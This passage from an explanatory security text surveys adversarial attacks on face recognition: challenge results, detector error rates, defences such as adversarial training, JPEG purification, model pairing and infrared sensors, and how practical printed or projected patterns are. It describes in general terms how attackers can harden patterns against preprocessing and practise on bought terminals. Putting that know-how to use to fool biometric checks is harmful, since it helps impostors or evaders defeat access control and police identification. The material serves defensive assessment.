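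*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a public contest that the International Joint Conference on Biometrics held for defenders in 2025. The organisers computed digital attacks on an ArcFace network and used them against the entries, which were different networks, so the contest was a black-box test of whether the attacks transfer. Entrants in one track submitted detectors of altered pictures, and those in the other submitted recognition systems designed to keep working under attack.

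The best detector overall, from the BioLab team, missed 0.19% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. The Roma team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of the clean pictures but missed 8.7% of the altered ones. With a million honest travellers at a gate, the first would cause about 35,000 false alarms and the second about 4,300. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detectors and didn't try to evade them.

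The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against three of the recognition systems. Tremoço and colleagues give no threshold for these rates. The first row gives the equal error rate without an attack, which is the error rate when a system makes both kinds of error equally often. "Scaled" and "patch-wise" are gradient methods.

| Test | Blurring the input | Restoring the input with a network | Adversarial training |
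|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (equal error rate) | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Impersonation, scaled | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Impersonation, patch-wise | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Evasion, scaled | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Evasion, patch-wise | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Evasion, grid of black lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Evasion, corrupted pixel bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |

Blurring won the track, but it may not be the best defence, because the teams used different recognition networks and the winner's was much more accurate to begin with. Restoring the picture worked better against both patch-wise attacks. The adversarially trained system made errors on 39% of ordinary pairs, not far from guessing, so its poor results are weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

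The two most successful attacks, a grid of black lines and corrupted pixel bits, needed no gradients. Both destroy much of the picture, so it's unsurprising that a system then fails to recognise someone. They caused only evasion, and covering part of the face with a scarf can have a similar effect.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, with the correct names, to the training data. Computing new attacks throughout makes training slower, and the network mainly learns to resist the kind of attack it has seen. Tong and colleagues tested a method that trains on pictures with a computed rectangle over part of the face. It made VGGFace fairly resistant to glasses and stickers, but patterned face masks still evaded it. On FaceNet, the success of masks fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers remained much more effective. Masks still succeeded more than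 70% of the time on four of the five retrained networks.

Purification tries to remove the pattern before the network processes the picture. In Mahmoudifar's experiment, resaving the picture as a heavily compressed JPEG reduced the success of the seven-update attack from 66% to 40% over both kinds of pair. The system still classified correctly 99.5% of the clean pairs it had previously got right. But the attacker had computed the changes without the compression. An attacker who knows about the compression can include it in the calculation and look for a change that survives. Purification also does little against large printed patterns, which look like any other object on the face. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a variant that cleans only the pictures a detector has flagged. This avoids altering honest users' pictures unnecessarily, but it depends on the detector catching the attack.

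Model pairing, running several networks side by side, limits the attacker's success rate to that on the hardest network to fool. For Adv-TGD that would be at most 63%, the rate on FaceNet. However, an attacker who optimises against several surrogates is already preparing for such a system. Pairing can also wrongly reject more genuine users. If each of two networks rejects 1% of them, the pair may reject up to 2%.

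Adding a second sensor is a more fundamental defence, because the pattern then has to work against both an ordinary camera and an infrared or depth sensor. A projector that emits only visible light should leave an infrared picture almost unchanged, and a printed pattern doesn't alter the depth of a nose. Like liveness checks, this defence requires extra hardware. Depth sensing can also be attacked, and researchers have designed projected patterns that distort the depth measurement.

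### Are physical attacks too fragile to matter?

Many engineers regard these attacks as impractical outside the laboratory, and there is good evidence for their view. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, computed evasion attacks on ArcFace and tested them on the same network, changing only the program that finds and crops the face. The tests were digital, with a threshold set for an FMR of one in 20. Nearly every attack succeeded when the cropping program was the one used to compute it. With a different program, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. Even with the same program, the altered pixels slightly shifted where the program detected the face, and this alone weakened two of the three attacks.

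If a slightly different crop can do this, a moving person in changing light should have a larger effect. Jiang and colleagues got their near-perfect results in an office with fixed lighting. A liveness check may also reject the pattern, as one did with most faces that carried a patch in Le Roux and colleagues' tests, and a guard would notice a projector.

But an attacker can prepare for much of this variation. When Croft and colleagues computed the changes over several croppers and image sizes at once, one attack's success rate against an unfavourable cropper rose from 66% to 90%. An attacker can also buy the same type of door terminal and practise on it at home. If the door allows several attempts, the pattern doesn't have to work every time.

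A better reason for doubt is that impersonators rarely need to optimise a pattern. To optimise one that matches Anna, an attacker must have her template, a photograph of her or access to her scores. Someone with a photograph can often use a simpler presentation or injection attack instead. Nothing in the reports on the court cases described earlier suggests that any fraudster optimised a pattern against a network.

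The calculation is worthwhile where Anna's own face would expose the attacker. An unattended door with a good liveness check is one example, since it rejects photographs but has to accept people who wear glasses. The attack must work physically there, so its fragility gives the operator some protection. Another example is a portrait that an official compares with the applicant. If Berta uploads a file that the official accepts as her portrait but the software matches to Anna, no camera or lighting interferes, so the digital transfer results apply.

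A person trying to evade recognition can also wear a hat, scarf or face mask, so a computed pattern is useful mainly where covering the face is forbidden or would attract attention. Police searches that return a list of candidates without a threshold may still include the right person far down the list.

Published success rates aren't enough to determine the risk at a particular door, because nearly all of them were measured at looser thresholds or with other cameras. To measure it, the operator would have to let testers compute patterns against its own recognition network and wear them in front of its own device, with the threshold and number of attempts that the door allows.
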